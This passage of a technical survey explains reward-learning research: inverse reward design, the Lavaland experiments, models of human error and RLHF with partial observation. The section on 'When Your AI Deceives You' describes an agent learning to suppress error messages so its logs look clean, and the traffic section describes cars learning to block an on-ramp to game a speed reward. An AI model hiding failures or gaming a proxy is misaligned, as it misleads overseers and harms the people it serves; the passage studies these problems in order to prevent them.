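The second row shows why the normalising term matters. The detour is worth 3 whether or not lava is harmful, so exp(β w·φ̃) is about 20 for both candidates. But if lava is harmless, the designer could have had a robot that earned 5, so Z(w) is e⁵ + e³, or about 168. If lava is harmful, Z(w) is only about 20. The likelihood of the detour proxy is therefore 12% if lava is harmless and nearly 100% if it is harmful.

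The main benefit for a designer with limited foresight is that her reward has to work well only in the situations she considered. She doesn't need to anticipate lava or assign it a reward. But someone still has to supply the features, the initial probabilities, a value for β and a record of which situations those were.

### Computing the normalising term

Real designers can choose from far more than two proxies. With six features and ten possible weights for each, there are a million possible proxies, and the agent has to solve a planning problem for each one to find out how it would behave under that proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations.

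One is to draw a sample of proxies and add up the terms for those. They found that it helped to include the candidate w itself as one of the proxies:

Z(w) ≈ exp(β w·φ_w) + Σ exp(β w·φᵢ),

where φ_w and φᵢ are the feature totals under w and under the sampled proxies. (The paper prints the first term without its exponential, evidently by mistake.) Including w ensures that the sum contains behaviour that is good by the candidate's own standard. In the lava example, a sample that happened to contain only detour proxies would leave out the e⁵, and the detour would no longer count as evidence.

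The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories, raised to the power β:

Z(w) ≈ (Σ exp(w·φ(ξ)))^β,

where ξ runs over all the trajectories in the training environment. This turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers a reward from demonstrations. The agent works out what it would do under the proxy and then pretends that the designer demonstrated this behaviour β times. If β is 10, it counts the proxy as ten demonstrations.

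### Planning for the worst of several rewards

An agent that maximises its expected reward behaves as if it were certain of the average reward. In the lava example, the average was low enough to keep the robot off the lava. But if the probability of −10 were 10%, crossing would be worth 4 on average, and the robot would cross.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar case, with a reward learned from an expert's demonstration. A shortcut crossed one tile whose reward the demonstration left unclear. By the average reward, the shortcut was worth 8.0 and the detour 5.2. When the agent maximised the average minus two standard deviations, the shortcut was worth 2.7, and the agent took the detour.

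Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw several rewards from the inferred distribution and have the agent choose the trajectory with the highest worst-case value across them. If at least one sampled reward assigns −10 to lava, crossing is worth −5 in the worst case and the detour is worth 3, so the agent takes the detour. But the sample may miss a rare possibility. If the probability of −10 is 10%, ten independent samples will all miss it 35% of the time.

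The agent can judge a trajectory by the sampled reward that is worst for it overall, or by the worst one at each step. The second version is more cautious, because the agent then treats both lava and ice on a path as harmful even if no single sample penalizes both. It was also much more robust in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest this is because the whole-trajectory version needs one sample that captures the worst case for every type of terrain.

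Worst-case planning also depends on the zero point of each candidate reward function. Suppose the left path is worth 8 and the right path 7 under one candidate, and 1 and 3 under another. The worst cases are 1 for left and 3 for right, so the agent goes right. Adding 10 to both values under the second candidate doesn't change the preferences it represents, but the worst cases become 8 for left and 7 for right, so the agent goes left.

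The candidates therefore need a common reference point. One option is to give the starting state a value of 0 under every candidate, so that a very uncertain agent tends to stay where it is. Another is to give the average behaviour in training a value of 0. This worked best in the preliminary comparison, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this was because their test maps resembled the training map.

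### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps they call Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They compared a literal agent with agents that used one of the two approximations and planned for the worst case, and measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

In the side-effects test, the robot had an indicator for each type of terrain, including lava, but the designer had written the proxy for a map without lava. In the reward-hacking test, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A literal agent may head for the lava if its proxy relies on the wrong sensor. The inferring agent treats a reward based on either sensor as equally plausible, so it prefers a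 cell that both sensors identify as the target. A parcel robot could likewise treat "on a desk" and "on the recipient's desk" as equally plausible goals, since they always agreed in the designer's examples.

In both tests, the inferring agents entered lava less often than the literal one.

In two harder tests, the robot had no indicator for lava. It received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer intended rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and had forgotten that lava might exist. In one test, she fitted a reward directly to the 50 numbers, using 1,000 examples of the known terrains. The results were much like those of the simpler tests. In the other, she trained a classifier to recognise the three known terrains and attached her rewards to its output. All the agents did worse in this test. The classifier had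 to assign each lava cell to one of the known types, so it had a fair chance of labelling at least one as the target.

The designer in these experiments was simulated and the proxy suited the training map, so the results show that the inference can work when its assumptions hold. They don't show how much the inference adds beyond simple caution, because it wasn't compared with an agent that just avoids unfamiliar terrain. The measure also doesn't penalize excessive caution, so a robot that never moved would get a perfect score.

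### What the inference needs

This method works only if the true reward is among the candidates, or close to one of them. The designer who wanted her robot to avoid wet courtyards had seen only the cobbled one. If the only candidates are fall penalties, the agent will infer that the penalty is between 10 and 100. Every penalty in that range makes the robot cross wet paving, so it will cross even if it plans for the worst case. If the candidates had included a direct penalty for wet ground, the agent would have been unsure whether to cross.

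The agent also needs to know which environments the designer examined. Suppose the record includes a map with lava that she never looked at, and the proxy makes the robot cross the lava. With β = 1, the agent becomes 99.96% sure that lava is harmless, as in the third row of the table. The same happens if she looked at the map but missed the mistake. Experienced practitioners often write invalid rewards even for simple tasks they have studied. A lower β makes the agent less confident in these false conclusions, but it also makes the agent doubt the designer when she was right.

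Even a correct inference can lead to too much caution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a risk-averse robot will avoid a giant pot of gold if it has never seen one. Suppose an unfamiliar cell is worth 100 with 90% probability and −10 otherwise. A path that crosses it and otherwise earns 5 is worth 94 on average but −5 in the worst case. A robot that plans for the worst case therefore takes the detour, which earns 3.

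Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use a different worst case. They consider the set of rewards that fit the evidence, without assigning probabilities to them, and minimise the largest possible loss. For planning, the loss is the difference between the best return available under a given reward and the return the agent gets.

| Unfamiliar cell | Largest loss from crossing | Largest loss from the detour |
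|---|---|---|
| Worth 0 or −10 | 8 | 2 |
| Worth 100 or −10 | 8 | 102 |

An agent that has to pick one of the two paths would avoid the lava but go for the gold. Adding a constant to all returns under one candidate doesn't change the losses, so this rule needs no reference point. But because the rule doesn't use probabilities, the agent would go for the gold even if gold were extremely unlikely. Lazzati and Metelli also use the smallest achievable worst-case loss to measure how uninformative the evidence is for a given task. If that loss is too large, the agent needs more information from the designer. Their algorithm covers only a simpler problem, judging how much better one policy is than another.

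*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) has the agent do as well as possible under the worst reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. The designer must set this correlation and supply a reference policy, so she has to know roughly how good her proxy is before she uses it.

### Designing for one environment at a time

If a reward has to be good only where the designer looked, she can write a separate one for each place she looks at. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, combine such rewards by multiplying their likelihoods:

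P(w | all the proxies) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) × P(w̃₂ | w, M₂) × …

Here w̃₁ is the proxy for environment M₁, and so on. Suppose a designer assigns a reward of −1 for getting close to a vase in a room with no people, and −1 for getting close to a person in a room with no vase. Averaging the weights would halve both penalties, because each proxy gives 0 to whatever was missing from its room. Those zeros don't affect the inference, because they had no effect on the robot's behaviour.

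Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people who wrote rewards for grid maps and 60 who wrote them for a simulated robot arm working near a person and a vase. Writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than writing one joint reward for all of them, and it led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Treating the joint reward as evidence also improved its results, but separate rewards still did better. However, the participants saw the desired trajectory, so they didn't have to work out what they wanted, which is often the harder part of designing a reward.

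In further experiments on grid maps, the average savings were smaller, at 25.7% in time and 43.6% in regret. Separate design helped most when each map contained three or four of the five types of terrain. With two types, the trade-offs were easy with either method, and with all five, each map was as complicated as the whole task. Separate design saved a significant amount of time with five maps but not with three, seven or nine. Maps on which few rewards produced the right behaviour took longer to design for, but gave the agent more information about the intended reward.

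### Asking the designer questions

A proxy reward that works well in training shows which behaviour the designer likes best there, but not how she ranks the rest. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who wants an assistant to book flights. She adjusts its reward until it picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop, but forgets to penalise overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly chose one. Her final reward shows only that she likes the nonstop flight. The assistant could learn more by asking her to choose between two worse rewards, one that would lead it to book a $6 overnight flight and one that would lead it to book an $8 daytime flight. If she chooses the second, it can infer that she dislikes flying overnight.

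When a perfectly rational designer picks one of five proxy rewards, there are five possible answers, but comparing the proxies in pairs can distinguish 120 orderings. Mindermann and colleagues pick the questions from which the agent should learn the most about the intended reward. They also let the designer set one or a few weights while the program holds the others fixed.

In tests with 20 features and a simulated designer, even questions that used small, randomly chosen sets of rewards led to lower regret in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, after as few as five questions. Choosing the questions deliberately reduced regret further. But the inference used the same β that generated the simulated answers, and nobody would know a real designer's β.

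These questions can't solve the lava problem. Mindermann and colleagues point out that the agent can't infer the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment. To learn about lava, it has to show the designer an environment that contains some.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* does this by choosing new environments for her to examine. Besides the simulated tests, it reports a study in which 14 robotics experts wrote rewards for a self-driving car. When the program chose the environments they examined, their rewards led to the fewest violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, in new environments. Some of the most useful environments involved no violation, including several where the car narrowly missed another vehicle, which a search for crashes would have overlooked. But the program can choose only from environments people give it, so someone still has to include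 one with lava.

Repeated questions fit the view in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) that designers should expect to keep revising their rewards. The dissertation proves that, under general conditions, optimising any fixed proxy that leaves out something a person cares about eventually causes arbitrarily large losses, because the agent diverts shared resources from what the proxy omits to what it includes. But a suitable incomplete proxy can still improve outcomes close to the starting point, so the designer can make progress by updating it before conditions change too much.

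### When the designer was wrong about the training environment

Inverse reward design assumes that the designer and the agent have the same picture of the training environment. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, describe a robot with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. If the designer has mixed up the switches, she will reward pressing the wrong one. They argue that this leaves no single "true" reward to infer, because no reward produces the outcome she wants both in her picture of the environment and in the real one.

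The example works only because the robot can't act after pressing a switch. Their model rewards actions, so this leaves the designer only the presses to reward. A reward for arriving in the safe state would work whichever switch led there. This supports Sutton and Barto's advice to reward the goal and not the means. But many designers reward the means, and their mistaken beliefs then affect what the agent infers.

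In Mechergui and Sreedharan's own method, the agent uses the designer's picture of the environment to work out which states she may expect it to visit or avoid. It asks her about a state only if it can't satisfy all these possible expectations. Across 20 combinations of task and grid size, the average number of questions ranged from 1.4 to 14.25, and the agent never violated an expectation. A version of inverse reward design violated an average of 0.9 to 6 expectations. This is weak evidence against inverse reward design itself, because the version they tested skipped the Bayesian inference. Their method also requires the agent to know what the designer wrongly believes.

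Sometimes the proxy produces bad behaviour in the training environment itself. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) keep the proxy but learn a correction to add to it. In each round, a person compares the agent's behaviour under the current reward with that of a reference policy.

One task is to control self-driving cars so that traffic flows well. The proxy rewards average speed, so the cars learn to block the on-ramp and keep other vehicles off the motorway. Suppose blocking the ramp earns 10 and letting vehicles merge earns 6, but the person prefers letting them merge. The program could raise the 6 or lower the 10. It favours lowering the 10, because harmful proxies usually give some behaviour too much reward. Where the proxy already matches the person's preferences, the program tries not to change it.

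Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and a small gardening task. By the end, it had matched or beaten every alternative, including learning a reward from comparisons alone, on all four tasks, and it usually needed fewer comparisons. The researchers simulated the comparisons from the true reward and ran each method three times. In the insulin task, the repaired reward worked well at first, but results eventually got worse as the agent kept training on it.

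## Choosing a model of the designer's mistakes

Inverse reward design assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy reward if it produces behaviour she likes. If her mistakes don't fit this assumption, the agent may become confident in the wrong reward. Demonstrations, comparisons and ratings raise the same problem, because people make mistakes in all of them, and an agent needs a model of those mistakes to work out what a person wants.

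### One formula for many kinds of evidence

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a single model can cover many kinds of evidence. They treat whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, each of which stands for some behaviour by the robot. The probability that she chooses option c is

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′))),

where ψ(c) is the trajectory that c stands for, r is the reward of a trajectory, and the sum is over all her options c′. This is the softmax rule again, with different options for each kind of evidence.

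| What the person does | Her options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two trajectories | The two trajectories | Itself |
| Demonstrates a task | Every trajectory she could have shown | Itself |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it on | The robot stops there, or carries on as planned |
| Writes a proxy reward | Every proxy she could have written | What the robot does under that proxy |

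The last row is inverse reward design. The third row shows how a robot can learn from being switched off. The person could have left it alone, so she would probably rather it stood still than did whatever it was about to do.

For most kinds of evidence, the agent has to guess which options the person had. Suppose a person leads a robot round a courtyard because the gate is locked. If the robot counts going through the gate as one of her options, it will infer that she wants it to keep out of the courtyard. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong set of options can make the inference worse.

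One justification for the softmax rule starts with a person whose choices are, on average, within ε of the best. Softmax is the model of her choices that adds no other assumptions, and a larger ε means a smaller β.

### What β does to an inference

Suppose the designer of the parcel robot compares a careful delivery with a fast one and picks the careful one. The robot assigns equal prior probability to two reward functions, one that scores the careful delivery higher by 1 and one that scores the fast delivery higher by 1. She would pick the careful delivery with probability 1/(1 + e^−β) under the first and 1/(1 + e^β) under the second. By Bayes' rule, the robot's probability that she prefers careful deliveries becomes 1/(1 + e^−β).

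| β | After one choice of "careful" | After four choices of "careful" and one of "fast" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 57% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.99997% |

With β = 5, the robot is practically certain after five answers, even though one contradicts the other four. At that β, she would make a mistake only about once in 150 choices, so the contradiction is a sign that β is too high.

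The choice of β can also reverse a conclusion when two kinds of evidence conflict. Suppose the designer says she prefers the careful delivery but, using an awkward joystick, steers the robot through the fast one. If β is 2 for what she says and 0.5 for how she steers, the probability that she prefers careful deliveries is 82%, but a robot that mistakenly swaps the two values will calculate 18%.

### Why behaviour can't reveal preferences by itself

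A softmax model with a positive β assumes that people tend to choose what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an agent cannot learn from people's behaviour how rational they are if it starts with no assumptions.

They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner therefore contains all her rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her policy π if p(R) = π. To make the learner's task as easy as possible, they assume it already knows the environment and what the person would do in every situation.

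Suppose the designer picks the careful delivery every time. At least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward for careful and fast | What an agent serving this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, picks the highest reward | 1 and 0 | Deliver carefully |
| Anti-rational, picks the lowest reward | −1 and 0 | Deliver fast |
| Ignores the reward, always picks "careful" | 0 and 0, or any other values | Depends on the values |

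The proof of the main theorem uses the planner in the last row. For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces the policy, so behaviour can't rule out any reward. Anyone's behaviour can also be explained as anti-rational. If −p is the planner that produces, for each reward, the policy that p produces for the negative of that reward, then (−p)(−R) = p(R).

Other ambiguities in inferring rewards are less serious. Doubling all rewards doesn't change any preferences, and watching a rational person in enough different environments would resolve most of the other ambiguities. But more observation can't resolve this ambiguity, because the learner already knows everything the person would do.

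The agent can't guarantee a small loss by choosing a cautious policy either. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result on corrupted rewards, which shows that for every policy there is some reward under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest shortfall possible for any policy under any reward. Let R be the reward with the largest difference, D, between the best and worst policies. If the agent's policy falls short of the best by x under R, it falls short by D − x under −R, because reversing the reward turns the worst policy into the best. Since x and D − x add up to D, at least one of them must be D/2 or more.

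### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

When many explanations fit the same evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward.

No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because applying the planner to the reward produces the policy. But a few extra lines can turn a program for the policy into a bad pair that is about as simple as a compatible pair can be. One such pair combines a reward that is always 0 with a planner that always outputs the policy. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for anything else, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This second pair implies that people never make mistakes. Reversing the signs of a planner and its reward also adds little length, so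 every sensible pair has a counterpart of similar length with the opposite reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible pair, one that fits human judgements about what counts as a mistake, has a longer description than the bad ones. In an experiment they describe, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner has to reproduce such details. It also has to specify which choices are mistakes, but people disagree about this both between and within cultures, and even contradict their own earlier answers.

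This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the easiest part to doubt. If the brain computes choices from something like a planner and a reward, the shortest program for the policy may already contain both. The sensible planner-reward pair could then be the shortest, and the bad pairs would each need a few extra instructions. Under the usual prior, each extra bit halves the probability, so ten extra bits would make a bad pair about a thousand times less likely. But nobody knows whether the brain works this way, and program lengths depend on the programming language.

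Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. Counting running time as well as length still leaves bad pairs of planner and reward near the minimum. Asking only for a simple reward favours a reward of 0 everywhere, and asking only for a simple planner favours one that takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

### Normative assumptions

The learner therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a belief about the reward or the planner that it can't deduce from behaviour. An example is "People are more likely to choose what they want", which rules out both the anti-rational planner and the planner that ignores rewards.

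An assumption about how a person thinks might also work. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet instead of folding. She may want to win money, or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. Her cards are strong, but Bob has been betting confidently. She would call if she wanted money and trusted her cards, or if she wanted Bob to win and trusted his confidence.

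Alice's reasoning could show whether she wants money or Bob. She wants money if she estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls because her estimate is above 50%, and she wants Bob if she estimates them from his manner and calls because her estimate is below 50%. Using this method on a real person would require knowing which activity in her brain represents the cards, the chances and so on, and this also takes assumptions.

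Every working system makes some normative assumption, and people make them constantly. People often agree about what somebody else wants, so the theorem implies that they share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. Rewards can still be inferred with such assumptions, but a designer can't expect more data to correct a wrong model of her mistakes. Telling the agent what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, since the agent then has to assume that people mostly mean what they say.

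### Misreading a person's decision theory

A model of how people choose includes a decision theory, even if nobody picked one deliberately. Suppose a system watches a woman take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that is right 90% of the time. She wants money and follows CDT, but the system assumes that everyone follows EDT, under which taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000.

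With utility in units of $100,000 and β equal to 1, the system assigns a probability of about 1 in 3,000 to a person who wants money taking both boxes, and a probability close to 1 to a person who wants to avoid money doing so. If it initially assigned a 1% probability to the person wanting to avoid money, seeing them take both boxes once raises that probability to 97%.

The opposite error does much less harm. If the system assumes CDT and sees an evidential theorist take one box, it calculates that she gave up only $1,000, or 0.01 units. The probability it assigns to her wanting to avoid money rises from 1% to 1.01%.

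The post *Problems integrating decision theory and inverse reinforcement learning* describes a system that assumes people make no mistakes, so it treats even a $1,000 loss as decisive evidence of what a person wants. If it also assumes CDT, it infers that a person who takes one box in Newcomb's problem wants the opposite of what she really wants. If she could also have taken nothing, her choice would show that she doesn't simply dislike money, but the system would still reject the correct hypothesis that she wants as much money as possible.

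The system could try to infer her decision theory along with her reward, but it can't separate the two using only her behaviour in Newcomb's problem. Taking both boxes fits a causal theorist who wants money and an evidential theorist who doesn't. Simpler choices would help, since somebody who accepts $1,000 when no predictor is involved probably wants money, whichever theory she follows. According to the post, averaging over many situations works only if Newcomb-like problems don't dominate them, and people may change their behaviour if they know a system is learning from it. A person who normally takes one box might take both to show that she likes money, if the system will later control far more than the boxes contain.

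### Small errors in the assumed behaviour

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, asked how wrong an inferred reward can be if the model of behaviour is slightly wrong. Their learner sees a person's policy and looks for a reward that would produce it according to the model. They measure the distance between the inferred reward and the true one on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where the orders are opposite. For softmax and many similar models, they found:

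| What the model gets wrong | Best guarantee on the distance |
|---|---|
| β | 0, however wrong β is |
| The discount factor, by any amount | None below 0.5 |
| The probabilities of what follows each action, by any amount | None below 0.5 |
| The person's policy, by any small amount | None below 1 |

The first row holds because a wrong β multiplies every inferred difference between policies by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. For example, if a person picks the careful delivery 73% of the time, the learner infers that it is better by 1 with β = 1 and by 10 with β = 0.1.

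An error in the discount factor doesn't cancel out like this. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.9 can pay 900 now to get 1,000 at the next step. This is worth −900 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 0 to her, so she is indifferent. A learner that assumes 0.89 can explain her indifference by inferring that the payment costs her only 890. The deal would then seem to be worth 10 under her real discount factor. That error could outweigh everything else she cares about, and it grows in proportion to the sums involved.

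The last row concerns preferences that barely affect behaviour. If a person picks one of two options 50.1% of the time, a learner that estimates this rate correctly infers a tiny preference for that option, but a learner that estimates it at 49.9% infers a tiny preference for the other.

These are worst-case results, and typical errors may be much smaller. In the example about payments, an agent that planned with the same wrong discount factor would still be indifferent, as she is. The mistake would matter if someone used the inferred reward with a different discount factor or in another environment. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might give better guarantees, but only if the true reward remains among them. They advise examining inferred rewards carefully and combining several sources of data.

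### Fitting β to the person

A wrong β is harmless only if the learner has seen enough to know the person's policy and can scale its rewards freely. Real systems have only a few answers and a limited range of candidate rewards. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) studies whether estimating β for each person and each kind of feedback helps under these conditions.

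To estimate β, researchers tell the person what reward to pursue, ask for feedback as though that reward were her own, and choose the β that makes her answers most likely. For example, if the two options in each of 20 comparisons differ in reward by 1 and she picks the better one 16 times, the best estimate of β is log(16/4), or about 1.4. This partly gets around the impossibility result, because the reward is known during the test. It still requires the normative assumption that she adopts the reward she was given and errs in the same way when she pursues her own.

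An experiment in simulated grid worlds with 1,000 candidate rewards used four calibration rewards with five answers each, followed by five answers about the unknown reward. The fitted β did about as well as the true one. It did much better than the common default of β = 1 when the simulated people made many mistakes.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If a person picks an option that is worse than the best by 1, the model gives that choice a probability of at most e^−β under her true reward. This is 37% at β = 1 but 0.005% at β = 10, so a learner that overestimates β may nearly rule out the right reward because of a single slip. If the learner underestimates β, it stays less certain than it could be. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend a low estimate when a good one isn't available.

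In further simulations of people with systematic biases, fitting β helped with people who were short-sighted and with people who judged an experience mostly by its most intense moments, but not with people who misjudged how likely good outcomes were. A learner that knew the exact bias often did much better than one with a fitted β. For extremely short-sighted people, with a discount factor of 0.1, a softmax model could match the behaviour closely, but it did so about equally well with many different rewards. A designer therefore shouldn't treat a good match with behaviour as evidence that the inferred reward is right.

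The value of β also affects which kind of feedback an agent should ask for. Demonstrations were the most informative when people had a high β, but comparisons were better when β was low. A person with a low β demonstrates almost at random, so the trajectory usually reveals little, whereas the agent can choose two trajectories whose comparison is informative.

The study with real people had only seven participants, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The controls were deliberately slippery to make demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved the inference from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered nearly perfectly. Fitting β was especially helpful when the agent chose which kind of feedback to request.

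One β per person and kind of feedback may still be too crude. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β with the person's answer. If β depends only on the question, the learner discounts every answer to a question that invites bias, including answers from people who avoided the bias. For instance, if people tend to favour longer texts, a vote for the shorter of two texts is better evidence than a vote for the longer one.

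People may also still be learning what works. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person whose average loss from her mistakes shrinks towards zero. Given only this information about her, an algorithm can infer her preferred action in each state but not how she ranks the other actions. If her choices also follow a softmax-like rule, the paper bounds the error in the inferred reward in terms of how often she visits each state.

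### People who see only part of what happened

A person who chooses sensibly can also mislead the learner if she doesn't know everything that happened. In *When Your AI Deceives You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare examples of an agent's behaviour, a program fits a reward to their choices, and the agent trains on that reward. In their model, a person sees only part of what happened, forms beliefs about the whole, and chooses by applying the softmax rule to the expected return under those beliefs. Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything, so it learns how good the behaviour looks to her.

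In their main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install a second program that needs it. The person sees only a log. A failed second installation lowers her reward by 5 compared with stopping after the driver. The agent can also suppress the error message, and a hidden failure lowers her reward by 5 + r because she can't deal with it right away.

If the log shows only the driver, the agent either stopped there or hid a failure. Let q be the probability she assigns to a hidden failure. She then values the log at −q(5 + r), compared with −5 for a log with an error message. If r is 1 and q is 10%, she values the two logs at −0.6 and −5, so RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors. With the same r, she would have to be more than 83% sure that the agent had hidden a failure to prevent this.

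That much suspicion can teach the agent to continue when it should stop. Suppose the second installation is so likely to fail that the agent should stop after installing the driver. Stopping also produces a clean log, which the suspicious person rates lower. So the agent learns to attempt the installation openly, although she would be better off if it stopped.

Lang and colleagues call the hiding of errors deceptive inflation, because people overestimate the agent more than the alternative and it looks at least as good. They call the open attempt overjustification, because the agent gives up real value so that people underestimate it less. They prove that when each state always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of the two compared with the best policy. The gap between its apparent and real value is larger than the best policy's. This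 gap equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so the overestimate must be larger or the underestimate smaller.

A learner that knows the person's beliefs can sometimes recover the correct returns. The reward for a state affects every history that contains it, so clear evidence about some histories can resolve doubt about others. If the learner can recover the returns this way, small errors in the beliefs it assumes cause only small errors in the returns it infers.

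In the driver example, however, some ambiguity remains because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. If the person thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent was suppressing errors, the learner can infer only a weighted average from her choices, 0.2 times the reward for a success with suppression plus 0.8 times the reward for a success without it. Raising the first reward by 8 and lowering the second by 2 leaves this average unchanged, so the learner may conclude that she likes the agent to suppress errors.

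### Beliefs about what the agent can do

Even a judge who sees everything in two video clips has to imagine what the agent would do next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A judge who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the short road. If the trained car drives badly, it may drive off the cliff.

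Suppose the safe choice is worth 0, and the risky one leads to a point where the agent wins 1 or loses 1. A judge who expects the agent to lose 20% of the time values the risky choice at 0.6 and recommends it. If the agent really loses 70% of the time, the choice is worth −0.4. Dandekar and colleagues argue that judges should therefore base their preferences on the best policy that training can produce. Under simplifying assumptions, including judges who never answer at random, they prove that an error of δ in a judge's estimate of one Q-value lowers the agent's expected return by at most δ/(1 − γ).

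They tested this idea in a 7 × 7 grid with cliffs. The agent took random actions a fixed share of the time, and simulated judges assumed a value for that share, which might be wrong. The table gives the average return after training.

| Random actions the judge assumed | Agent: 0% random | Agent: 10% random | Agent: 30% random | Agent: 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
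| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. But assuming a perfect agent never lowered the result by more than about 1.1, while wrongly assuming a clumsy one lowered it by up to 6.2. In this grid, unsure judges would have done better to overrate the agent, though this might not hold where a single mistake is catastrophic.

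A study with human participants found that such beliefs do affect people's preferences. One group first watched a self-driving car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one clip in each pair showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group. Those who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. The analysis included only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

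Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing judges what the current agent does before asking for their preferences. They warn that the examples must be representative, since a company could select videos to steer the judges.

### Many judges and one reward

RLHF usually combines answers from many people, and these can conflict even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose three judges rank answers A, B and C from best to worst. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two judges then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majorities violate transitivity, so no reward can reproduce them.

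Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how this problem depends on the detail in a reward model's representation, the list of numbers that the model turns each answer into before computing its reward. Two answers with the same representation must get the same reward. Dong and colleagues prove that the model's excess loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the judges' combined preferences, is the sum of two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different answers as the same. The agreement cost comes from preferences that no single reward can fit, such as the circle above. A more detailed representation tends to lower the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost, because it reveals more conflicts.

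In the example with three answers, a model that can distinguish all of them minimizes its loss by giving them equal rewards, so it predicts 50% for every pair instead of two thirds. Its loss is about 0.057 per comparison, all of it agreement cost. A model that can't distinguish A from C also minimizes its loss by predicting 50% for every pair. Its loss is the same, but all of it is embedding loss.

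Dong and colleagues found the same opposing trends in synthetic data and in people's preferences about jokes and types of sushi. The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, presumably because of how the researchers fitted or restricted the rewards. The trade-off alone can't explain this, because a reward computed from a more detailed representation could ignore the extra detail, so its best fit to the same data would be at least as good.

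A softmax model with a single β would treat the minority view on each pair as a mistake, although all three judges were perfectly consistent. Neither a better estimate of β nor a more detailed reward model can remove this kind of conflict. The designer has to decide how much weight to give each judge's preferences.
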